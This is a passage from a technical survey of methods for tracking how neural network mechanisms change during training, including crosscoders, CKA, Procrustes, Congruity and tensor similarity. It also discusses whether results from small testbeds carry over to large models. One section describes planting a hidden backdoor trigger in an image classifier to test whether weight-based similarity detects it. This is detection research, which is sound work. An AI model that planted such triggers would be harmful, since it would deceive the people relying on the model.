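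The crosscoder's objective explains this, because it favours shared features when space is short. Suppose that a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 at a checkpoint and incurs a penalty of 1 there. The net gain is 4 if both checkpoints use the feature, but 2 if only one does. An exclusive feature must therefore reduce the error more at its one checkpoint to be learned in place of a shared one. In comparisons of real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. A crosscoder may therefore represent least clearly the features that a tracking study is looking for.

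They eased the problem by reserving some features for what the models have in common and applying a lower penalty to these. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also reserves features for each model separately. Its toy test has 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions, with 51 concepts exclusive to each model. The second model's concepts also pass through a random affine map, so even a shared concept has unrelated directions in the two models.

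The crosscoder with reserved features was most clearly better at finding exclusive concepts when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. Some of its false positives were shared concepts that it assigned to one model. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, so stopping a crosscoder's training early will make two models look more alike than they are.

When features are reserved for each model, the number of exclusive features reflects the researcher's settings and is useless as a measure of change. In its comparison of Llama and Qwen, the study reserved 5% of 131,072 features for each model, or about 6,550. These features can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction, however similar the models are, so a crosscoder comparing two identical checkpoints would still label thousands of features as exclusive. The study notes that most of the features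 it found this way didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommends the method only for picking candidates to investigate further.

### Two ways to invent a new feature

A standard crosscoder can also report a feature as exclusive to one model when both models have it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced two such errors to the penalty on the length of the directions.

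They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature's activation is 1 and that it contributes an amount $a$ to a checkpoint's activations. The crosscoder chooses the length $d$ of the feature's direction there by minimising

$$(a-d)^2 + \lambda d,$$

which gives $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 1 at the later checkpoint gives a length of 0.8. A contribution of 0.15 at the earlier one gives a length of zero, so the feature looks entirely new.

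Complete shrinkage can also make a feature seem to emerge later than it did. If the feature's contribution grows steadily over four checkpoints, from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4, the learned lengths are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.2. A researcher would conclude that the feature emerged at the third checkpoint, and might mistake its gradual growth for a sudden transition.

The second error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different features to represent the same concept in the two models. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is $f(\lVert d^A\rVert + \lVert d^B\rVert)$ for one shared feature and $f\lVert d^A\rVert + f\lVert d^B\rVert$, the same amount, for two exclusive features with the same activation. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One feature was exclusive to the base model and the other to the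 chat model, but they had exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, they measured how much of the supposedly missing feature was present in the base model. They took the feature's direction in the chat model and calculated the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fitted the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

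Dividing the base model's number by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is exclusive to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it. The same calculation can show why a feature was mislabelled as exclusive. If the missing feature is in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it is in the reconstruction, other features are representing it. By this test, most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model were artefacts.

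BatchTopK largely solved the problem. It does not penalize the length of a direction, so a small contribution needn't shrink to zero. It also limits how many features can be active at once, which favours one shared feature over two exclusive ones because the shared feature takes up only one place. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed the test.

Minder and colleagues didn't have a known answer for Gemma, so they checked the result by intervention. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on them, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the chat model. They measured this over an early stretch of each answer, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked as most exclusive by the norm closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder,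 the ranking didn't help identify the features that closed the gap. Even with BatchTopK, much of the difference between the models remained in the part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct.

### When a feature's direction rotates

The most serious failure for tracking is when training rotates a feature's direction and a dictionary represents the change as one feature disappearing and another replacing it. Separate SAEs are the most prone to this error if the researcher matches features by direction. A crosscoder is more likely to avoid it because it can give one feature a different direction at each checkpoint. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparison of real models, the cosine similarity between a shared feature's two directions was most often close to 1, but some values were below zero.

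The penalty in the original crosscoder does not favor the single shared feature, because the penalty calculation for latent decoupling holds whatever the angle between the two directions. BatchTopK does favor it. However, the test that Minder and colleagues used to expose false exclusives becomes weaker as the angle grows. If a lone feature keeps its strength but rotates by an angle $\theta$, the ratio is $\cos\theta$. They accepted features with a ratio below 0.5 in the reconstruction, so a feature that had rotated by more than 60 degrees could pass as new.

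The toy models only partly test rotation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rotated the shared features in their toy model and used a crosscoder with the original type of penalty. The similarity between a feature's two learned directions fell as the rotation grew, as it should. They don't report how many rotated features the crosscoder split into two exclusive ones. The cross-architecture study tested three BatchTopK designs on concepts moved by a random affine map, which is a harsher change than a rotation because it also distorts angles and lengths. Its false positives included shared concepts, but all three designs were tested with the map, so comparing them can't show how many of those errors the map caused.

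A more direct test, which would take little compute, is to rotate a copy of one checkpoint's activations and train a crosscoder on the original and the copy. Only the basis differs between the two, so any feature the crosscoder assigns to just one of them is a false positive. Repeating this with rotations of different sizes, and with only some of the features rotated, would show how far a direction can move before a given crosscoder design fails to match it to the original.

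Something like this failure appears to happen in real comparisons. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, they found almost the same number of features exclusive to each model, and those they could interpret were active in similar contexts. Near-equal numbers would be expected if the crosscoder split each altered feature in two, leaving one on each side, but not if fine-tuning mostly added new features. The cross-architecture study also found these "mirror features" in its preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

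Rotation may not be the cause, though. In their basic toy model, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions. They got matching numbers when they let a feature activate on different texts in the two models. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. An independent replication of the crosscoder method didn't find matching numbers, so the effect may depend on the models or the training data.

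Researchers can look for some of these cases in a crosscoder they have already trained. If a feature exclusive to the earlier checkpoint and a feature exclusive to the later one are active on the same texts, they are probably a single feature whose direction changed. This check would miss a feature if the texts that activate it had also changed.

### Crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints

Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one covers only two states. In 2025, two groups applied crosscoders to checkpoints from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge and colleagues followed features through the training of Pythia models. They found that most features began to form around the same point and that more complex ones appeared later. They distinguish an early phase, in which the model learns the statistics of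 its text, from a later one in which it learns features.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints at a time, chosen because the model's performance and representations had shifted between them. They focused on grammatical abilities such as subject-verb agreement. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the task at each checkpoint, and used the relative sizes of these effects to judge when the feature became important. They report that some features emerge, some persist, and some are no longer used by the model.

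Neither group had a known history to compare with, so both relied on other checks. Ge and colleagues note that their two phases agree with earlier research on how transformers learn, and they link the features to performance on particular tasks. The agreement gives some support to the broad timing, but it can't confirm the history of any single feature. Complete shrinkage could also make features seem to form more abruptly than they did, if the penalty hid them while they were weak.

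Bayazit and colleagues' measure of causal importance is a stronger check, because a feature that affects the answers can't be a mere correlate, but it doesn't protect against the rotation error. Suppose the model used one feature for subject-verb agreement throughout, but the feature's direction rotated and the crosscoder split it in two. The first of the two would affect the answers only at the early checkpoints, and the second only at the later ones. Both effects would be real, but the measure would make it look as if the model had replaced one feature with another.

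## What similarity measures recover when the answer is known

A crosscoder can wrongly identify a rotated feature as a new one. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this error because rotation does not change its value, but it can produce other errors, even in a layer with only two hidden units.

### Two measures and what they ignore

Suppose we run two checkpoints on the same $n$ inputs and put one layer's activations into the matrices $A$ and $B$, with a column for each input. We first subtract each unit's average. Linear CKA is then

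$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^\top\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 for identical layers and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference between the two layers after the best possible rotation or reflection:

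$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert B - RA\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A\rVert_F^2 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert AB^\top\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If we first divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, as Ding, Denain and Steinhardt did in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), the distance lies between 0 and 2.

Rotating or reflecting the activations, reordering the neurons or changing the overall scale doesn't affect either measure. Stretching the activations along only some directions can change both, even if the next layer undoes the stretch.

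Take a layer with two uncorrelated units, each with variance 1. At the later checkpoint, the first unit's activations are ten times as large, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1. In other words, training has multiplied the hidden layer by diag(10, 1), and the next layer cancels this. The network gives the same output as before on every possible input. But $AA^\top$ is $n$ times the identity, $AB^\top$ is $n$ times diag(10, 1) and $BB^\top$ is $n$ times diag(100, 1), so

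$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10^2 + 1^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2+1^2}} = \frac{101}{141.4} \approx 0.71.$$

A researcher who saw CKA drop from 1 to 0.71 between neighbouring checkpoints might well report a transition. The drop can be larger in a wider layer. With 100 such units, CKA falls to 0.20 if only one grows tenfold.

CKA can also miss a real change. Suppose two units have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and training sets the second to zero. Any later step that used the second unit has lost that input, but CKA stays above 0.9999.

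| Change between checkpoints | Is the function the same? | CKA | Procrustes distance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, undone by the next layer | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| One of 2 equal units grows tenfold, undone by the next layer | Yes | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| One of 100 equal units grows tenfold, undone by the next layer | Yes | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| The weaker of 2 units disappears | No, if later layers used it | 0.99995 | 0.01 |

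Trained networks come close to both situations. Dingeto measured drift that involved stretching as well as rotation, and Lampinen and colleagues studied a network that relied on a feature explaining only about 5% of the variance in its last hidden layer.

### Earlier tests against known differences

One response is to give weak directions more weight. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does this by pairing directions in the two layers by their correlation alone, so stretching a direction makes no difference. Ding and colleagues compared BERT language models trained from different random starting weights. Under a common version of CCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. CKA did better on this test. Weak directions hold a lot of noise, and CCA weights that noise almost as heavily as the signal.

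Ding and colleagues then deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, until each measure showed a larger difference than it did between two models trained from different random initializations. They also trained probes to classify sentiment from the remaining directions. Before any deletions, the probes were 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Share of directions deleted before the measure registered it | Probe accuracy by then |
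|---|---|---|
| CCA (projection-weighted) | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

A larger benchmark tested whether each measure gave larger differences for networks whose performance differed more. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three. When language models differed in the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning, none of the measures predicted well how differently the models would handle unusual inputs. The known answer in these tests was always the performance of a model or a probe, so two checkpoints that solve a task equally well by different algorithms would count as the same.

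Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and treat the closest match as the best model of the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this approach in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with a network of known architecture and including a network of the same architecture among six candidates. CKA picked the right architecture for every target they tried, though some wrong candidates came close. Linear regression, which predicts one network's units from another's, sometimes failed. For some layers, it matched ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to a recurrent network.

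In the harder test, Han and colleagues left out the exact match and checked only whether the scores identified the right type of network. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets. For 15 of the target layers, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two types. The choice of inputs also mattered, since realistic images separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise. Researchers who follow a language model through training face the same choice when they pick texts for comparing checkpoints.

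*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, covering 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and six tests. In the test closest to a change of mechanism, the researchers added a shortcut to the training data, an artificial feature that indicated the label, and varied how often it was correct. They then tested whether each measure scored models trained with equally reliable shortcuts as more similar than models trained with shortcuts of different reliability. CKA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly for an image network (ResNet18) and a graph network, with a score of 1.00. For BERT they scored 0.38 and 0.43, and the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64.

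No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on image models and eleventh on graph models. Small choices in preparing the data also had large effects. On a test of whether BERT had learned from true or random labels, two Procrustes distances scored 0.49 and 0.86, though they differ only in whether the activations are first scaled to the same overall size. Klabunde and colleagues concede that they can't fully control what a model learns, so two models that behave alike may still work differently inside.

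In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) extend these measures by turning CKA's table of similarities between inputs into the probabilities of a random walk from one input to another. They can then compare walks of several steps, or multiply the tables of several layers to compare whole networks at once. Their versions gave the best results so far on the ReSi tests of whether a measure predicts differences in accuracy and in individual outputs.

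Comparing whole networks could help with component turnover, because moving part of a mechanism from one layer to another would change every layer-by-layer comparison. But longer walks make both errors above slightly worse if the similarities are linear. A walk of $t$ steps raises the variance of each direction to the power $t$. In the two-unit example, two steps turn variances of 100 and 1 into 10,000 and 1, so CKA falls from 0.714 to 0.707 and a weak unit counts for even less.

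### Congruity: comparing a network with its own variants

A CKA of 0.71 is hard to interpret without knowing how much two networks with the same mechanism usually differ. Sun and Toneva build this comparison into their method, Congruity. It estimates whether two networks share a mechanism without finding out what the mechanism is. For networks $h_1$ and $h_2$, it works as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its answers on the task. The mechanism should be the same in every variant.
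2. Draw two variants of $h_1$ and one of $h_2$, and check whether the two variants of $h_1$ are closer to each other than the first of them is to the variant of $h_2$.
3. Do the same with the roles of $h_1$ and $h_2$ reversed.
4. Repeat this many times. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of draws in which a network was closer to its own variant. Congruity is

$$1 - \lvert p_1 + p_2 - 1\rvert.$$

If the two networks have the same mechanism and equally varied variants, a network's own variant is closer about half the time. Both shares are then 0.5 and congruity is 1. If the mechanisms differ enough, a network's own variant is always closer, so both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. Shares of 0.6 and 0.5 give a congruity of 0.9, and shares of 0.99 and 0.98 give 0.03.

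The two shares in the formula can cancel out. Suppose all the variants of $h_2$ lie close to one point, and the variants of $h_1$ are scattered around that point at a distance of 1, in many directions. Two variants of $h_1$ are typically about 1.4 apart, but each is only about 1 away from the variants of $h_2$. So $p_1$ is near 0, $p_2$ is near 1, and congruity is near 1, although the distances separate the two groups perfectly. This could happen if one checkpoint has many more unused components than the other. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting both shares.

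The distance in step 2 is the error of the best linear map between the two networks' activations, taken in whichever direction fits worse. Sun and Toneva's formal definition doesn't allow the map to lengthen any vector. A rotation therefore adds no error, but the tenfold stretch in the earlier example does, because the map can shrink the large unit but can't enlarge the small one. If the variants differ from the original only in a few unused components, an exact copy with a stretched layer will be further from the original than any of them, and congruity will be near 0. Researchers could prevent this false alarm by including stretched copies among the variants.

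Sun and Toneva also prove several bounds that relate activations to mechanisms. In one of them, $\varepsilon$ is a limit on how far apart two mechanisms can be, $d$ is the distance between the networks' activations, and

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{c + 1}.$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the errors in converting linearly between each network's layers and its outputs, $\Delta$ is an upper limit on the difference between the two networks' outputs, and $c$ is a nonnegative constant. A lemma in the same paper proves that $d$ is never larger than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$, so the right-hand side of the bound is never positive. The bound therefore can't rule out that two networks share a mechanism, however much their activations differ, and the case for Congruity has to rest on experiments.

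### Six programs and two families of language models

The main experiment compared the networks that Sun and Toneva had trained to follow their six permutation programs, with 100 networks for each program. The networks had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads, and all were at least 96% accurate.

Networks that followed the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. If the 0.43 average includes pairs of networks that follow the same program, the average between different sorting programs was lower.

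This is the most relevant result for tracking, because the networks give nearly the same answers and the experimenters know that the algorithms differ. None of the studies above tests CKA or Procrustes in a comparable way. The graded scores also suit an answer key with several levels of detail. An alarm triggered only by very low congruity would detect a switch from sorting to counting, and a higher threshold could also detect a switch between sorting programs.

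The experiment leaves open how Congruity responds when a program's steps move to different components. The networks varied in size, so a step couldn't always be in the same place, but a direct test would train two groups of networks on one program, assign its steps to different components in each group, and check whether Congruity between the groups stays high. Sun and Toneva also compared only finished networks, so their results don't show how soon Congruity would detect a change during training, or what its value would be for a checkpoint that contains parts of two programs.

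Sun and Toneva next tested pretrained language models on sentences about John and Mary like those behind InterpBench's GPT-2 circuit, where the model has to name the person who receives the drink. Earlier studies had found that small and medium GPT-2 models solve this with the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. For each model, they made ten variants, each by replacing the outputs of some attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence with the two names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families.

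The result agrees with the earlier studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and details of architecture, so any measure that could distinguish the two families would give a similar pattern. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. The high scores within each family also need a closer look, because each variant has the same weights as its original and one would expect it to be much closer to the original than a model of another size is. It would help to know whether both shares were near 0.5 or whether they cancelled out.

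Scores from different settings aren't comparable. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 names a word's part of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting programs, even though GPT-2 was doing two different tasks.

To use Congruity, researchers must know which components they can alter without changing the mechanism. Sun and Toneva say a list of components that individually make no difference is enough. Existing methods can find these quickly, whereas finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. But these components may matter together, for example if one serves as a backup for another. Altering both would then change the mechanism in a variant that is supposed to preserve it. In a training run, researchers would have to make the list again at every checkpoint, and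 it would be least reliable during a transition, when two mechanisms may be present at once.

### Tensor similarity: comparing functions through the weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a measure called tensor similarity, which needs only the networks' weights, not activations or variants. Two networks score 1 exactly when one's function is a positive multiple of the other's, in line with their definition of sameness. The measure requires a modified architecture that has no ReLU or softmax and gets its nonlinearity by multiplying numbers together.

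The basic unit is a bilinear layer,

$$y = D\bigl((Lx)\odot(Rx)\bigr),$$

which computes two sets of weighted sums, multiplies them entry by entry ($\odot$) and combines the products. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also add a constant 1 to the input, which the examples here leave out. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, so a matrix $T$ of coefficients describes it completely: $y = \sum_{j,k} T_{jk}\,x_j x_k$.

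Different weights can give the same function. One network computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ with a single hidden unit. Another computes $x_1\cdot x_1 - x_2\cdot x_2$ with two. Both give $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, but their matrices are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine similarity of these matrices is only 0.71. The similarity of the raw weights is 0.55 if we pad the first network with an unused unit. The two off-diagonal entries of $T$ multiply $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$, which are equal, so only the sum of the entries affects the output, and here that sum is zero. Symmetrisation replaces both entries with their average, which turns $T$ into $T'$ and raises the similarity to 1.

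The measure then weights the coefficients as if the inputs came from a standard Gaussian distribution. For two functions $f$ and $g$ with symmetrised matrices $S$ and $S'$, the expected product of their outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)] = 2\sum_{j,k}S_{jk}S'_{jk} + \operatorname{tr}(S)\operatorname{tr}(S'),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Tensor similarity divides this by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$. Nobody has to draw any inputs, since the formula covers all of them.

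Tensor similarity can detect a difference between two functions that give the same output on every test image. Let $f = x_1^2$ and $g = x_1^2 + x_3x_4$, and suppose that $x_3$ and $x_4$ are pixels in a corner that is black, with value 0, in every test image. The two functions then agree on the whole test set. The formula gives $\mathbb{E}[fg] = 3$, $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 3$ and $\mathbb{E}[g^2] = 4$, so their tensor similarity is $3/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.87.

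Tensor similarity measures only the function a network computes, so it can't detect a switch from sorting to counting that leaves every output the same. Congruity is at least designed to detect such a switch.

### Planted changes in bilinear networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on four training runs. In the first, a network with one bilinear layer learned to read house numbers. It trained on the digits 0 to 4 at first, and the researchers added the others one at a time. They then continued training on the same data with a restarted learning rate, removed the 9s, and brought them back.

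Tensor similarity between checkpoints clearly separated the training stages with 9s from those without. CKA on the outputs and cosine similarity of the weights showed much weaker patterns. The researchers could also restrict tensor similarity to the weights behind one output. When they did this for the digit 9, all the stages without 9s formed one group, including the late stage after 9s were removed. The learning-rate restart caused no false alarm, because it stayed in the group with 9s.

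They also took the difference between checkpoints from before and after another network, started from a different random seed, learned the 9s. The main network's similarity to this difference fell when the 9s disappeared and recovered when they returned. Researchers could use the same approach to plant a change in one run and look for it in another. In this experiment, though, checking the network's answers on 9s would also have revealed the change.

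In the second run, a single bilinear layer learned addition modulo 113 over 100,000 steps. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorised solution and the final Fourier solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped to 100%, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. Truong's transformers also kept reorganising after they could generalise.

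In the third run, the researchers planted a hidden trigger by putting a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelling those images as 9s. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. For each measure, they calculated the average similarity between checkpoints from the same side of the change, minus the average similarity between checkpoints from opposite sides.

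| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, weights for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on triggered images gave the clearest separation, but a researcher can compare those only after finding the trigger. Tensor similarity can be computed without knowing the trigger, and the higher value for the digit 9 points to the affected output.

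These figures don't establish how reliable the detection is. If a network keeps drifting, neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than distant ones, so splitting the run at an arbitrary step will also give a positive separation. The measures may differ in how much they respond to this drift. Splitting a run without the trigger at the same step would show how much of the 0.24 comes from the planted change.

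Gaussian inputs can also represent real ones poorly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, drawn from nine different distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the outputs on the networks' own inputs was above 0.9 for eight distributions but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. In that case, many of the weights had no effect on the answers the network was trained to give, but they still counted towards tensor similarity. A tracking method based on this measure could therefore report a change that doesn't affect the output on any real input.

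The fourth run trained a small language model with two bilinear attention layers and about 2.9 million parameters. The researchers saved 101 checkpoints over 20,000 steps. The established measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, whereas tensor similarity showed distinct blocks with sharp boundaries. Nobody knows the true history of this run, so the researchers compared the blocks with a score for how well the model had learned common short sequences of tokens. The boundaries may be real transitions, but this comparison can't confirm that because the score kept changing through most of training.

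Symmetrising the coefficients of a deep network as a whole would take too much computation, so the method symmetrises each layer separately. As a result, it misses some cases in which two networks compute the same function. Suppose one network squares $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then multiplies the results, while another multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then squares the product. Both compute $x_1^2x_2^2$, but their first layers have no symmetrised coefficients in common, so the layer-by-layer similarity is 0.

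In deep networks, tensor similarity can drop either because the function changed or because the network reaches the same result through a different order of steps. The exact measure can't detect the second kind of change. The boundaries in the language model could reflect either kind.

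## How far the results carry over to large pretrained models

To trust a tracking method on a large model because it worked on a small network, researchers need an argument with three premises:

1. The method recovers known transitions in a testbed.
2. The testbed shares with large models the properties on which that success depends.
3. The transitions that happen in large models are of the kinds that the testbed contains.

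If all three are true, researchers have good reason to trust the method on a large model, but each is currently open to a serious objection.

### Recovering known transitions

No method has fully recovered known transitions. Researchers have tested probes mainly on networks before and after fine-tuning, dictionaries mainly on artificial activations, and similarity measures mainly on finished networks. They also had information that nobody has about a real model, such as the true number of features.

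A method's settings can determine what it finds in a real model. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 24.1% of the features in a crosscoder fitted to the output weights of Pythia-1B peaked early in training and then faded. When the crosscoder was fitted to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

One reply is to narrow the premise, for instance to the true claim that Congruity separates finished sorting networks from finished counting networks. A narrow premise supports only a narrow conclusion, but testers can widen the premise step by step. They should also fix every setting before they see the answer key, as they would have to on a real model.

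### Why failing an easy test counts for more than passing it

Most testbeds are easier to analyze than a large model because they have fewer features, fewer tasks and fewer things happening at once. A method that works on large models should nearly always pass an easy test, but many methods that don't work on them will pass too. Passing is therefore only weak evidence that a method works on large models.

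Suppose that a method is as likely as not to work on large models. If it works there, it has a 95% chance of passing the easy test, and if it doesn't, it has a 60% chance. The probability that it works on large models is then

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.60} \approx 61\% \text{ after a pass}, \qquad \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.40} \approx 11\% \text{ after a failure.}$$

Passing the easy test raises the probability by 11 points, and failing it lowers the probability by 39. Passing a second easy test may add even less, because a method that relied on a clean testbed to pass the first can probably do the same on the second.

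If working methods pass a harder test 70% of the time and the others pass it only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a method works to 88%, while a failure lowers it to 25%.

However, a failure is only weak evidence that a method won't work on large models if the testbed lacks something the method needs. For example, a gradient-based method might need larger gradients than those in InterpBench. Suppose methods that work on large models pass such a test 55% of the time, and other methods pass 50% of the time. If a method had a 50% chance of working on large models before the test, a failure lowers that chance only to $0.45/(0.45+0.50)$, or 47%.

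The failure may also be specific to one version of a method. A dictionary that is too small for its data, for example, can miss a feature that a larger one would find. Testers can check for both problems by supplying what was missing, such as larger gradients or a larger dictionary, and rerunning the test. If the method still fails, the failure is much more likely to carry over to large pretrained models.

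### Whether large models share the relevant properties

Testbeds differ from large models in almost every known way. InterpBench's weights resemble those of ordinary networks trained on the same tiny tasks, but this doesn't show that the collection resembles a language model.

A testbed needs to share with large pretrained models only the properties on which the method's success depends, but researchers rarely know which properties those are. Some regularities seem to hold across language models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) cites evidence that dictionary features recur from one model to another. But it also cites work in which information common to several models was easy to decode and had little influence on their predictions. A probe could therefore succeed on several models even if the information it decodes doesn't affect any model's predictions.

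Running the same test on known networks and on pretrained ones gives more direct evidence. Geng, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) for faithfulness, the score researchers use to judge circuits. To calculate it, researchers keep a circuit intact, replace the signals that reach it from the rest of the network, and measure how close the outputs stay to those of the whole network.

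Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They ran each circuit on new prompts, replacing the signals it left out with signals from other prompts, and counted how often its answer matched the whole network's. On one task, they counted valid answers instead. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the lower count.

Geng and colleagues used ten networks with known circuits from InterpBench and two pretrained models, GPT-2 small (on three tasks) and a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. On each task, they ran four automatic methods and compared the circuits each method found. The table gives the share of misranked pairs.

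| Method that found the circuits | Replacement signals | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | From another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| All four together | Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| All four together | Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |
| Edge attribution patching | From another prompt | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| The same with integrated gradients | From another prompt | 2.5% | 24.4% |
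| ACDC | From another prompt | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | From another prompt | 16.2% | 13.2% |

Faithfulness often misranks circuits in both InterpBench and large pretrained models. The replacement signals also rank in the same order in both, with zeros the worst. But InterpBench understates the misranking, by about half when the signals come from another prompt.

Of the circuits tested, faithfulness misranked those found with integrated gradients least often on InterpBench but most often in the pretrained models. A researcher who tested only on InterpBench might therefore have concluded that faithfulness was safest with this method. The rate was low on InterpBench partly because these circuits reproduced the network's answers almost perfectly, so many pairs were tied and couldn't be misranked. TopK dictionaries also looked more reliable on artificial data than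 on Gemma.

Geng and colleagues point out that the two groups differ in their tasks and in the circuits available for comparison, which could explain the overall gap. When they made the candidates themselves, by exchanging parts of a reference circuit for parts outside it, the pretrained models weren't clearly worse. With signals from another prompt, error rates ran from 4.4% to 7.8% across the pretrained tasks and from 0.7% to 16.3% across the InterpBench tasks. Most mistakes also had little effect on accuracy. Among discovered circuits, choosing the wrong one lowered accuracy by an average of about one to two percentage points in the pretrained models and less than half a point in InterpBench.

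To find the cause of the misranking, Geng and colleagues took 50 misranked pairs from the pretrained models and 50 from InterpBench, and restored some of the network's original signals. This reversed the ranking for 49 of the pretrained pairs and 47 of the InterpBench pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made success more likely, but they counted a success only if it also worked on new prompts. The result suggests that replacing the surrounding signals disturbs a circuit in much the same way in both settings. This supports using InterpBench to study the cause of the misranking, though not to estimate how often it occurs.

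The study is limited as evidence about large models, partly because GPT-2 small is small by current standards. It also compares circuits by their behaviour, so a circuit could do best in the comparison without being the mechanism that the network uses. The published circuits for pretrained models aren't reliable enough to check whether it is. The one for completing documentation gave the model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, whereas all ten InterpBench references exceeded 97%.

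Misranking matters for tracking because many researchers search for the circuit separately at every checkpoint. If the better of two circuits scores higher on faithfulness at one checkpoint and the worse one scores higher at the next, the mechanism will seem to have changed even if it hasn't.

### Whether real transitions are of the kinds tested

Most evidence about transitions in pretrained language models comes from models with public checkpoints. In an influential early study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They looked most closely at indirect object identification, the task about John and Mary that Sun and Toneva also used.

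At the end of training, Pythia's algorithm for this task has three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that one name, John, has occurred before.
2. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to steer later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

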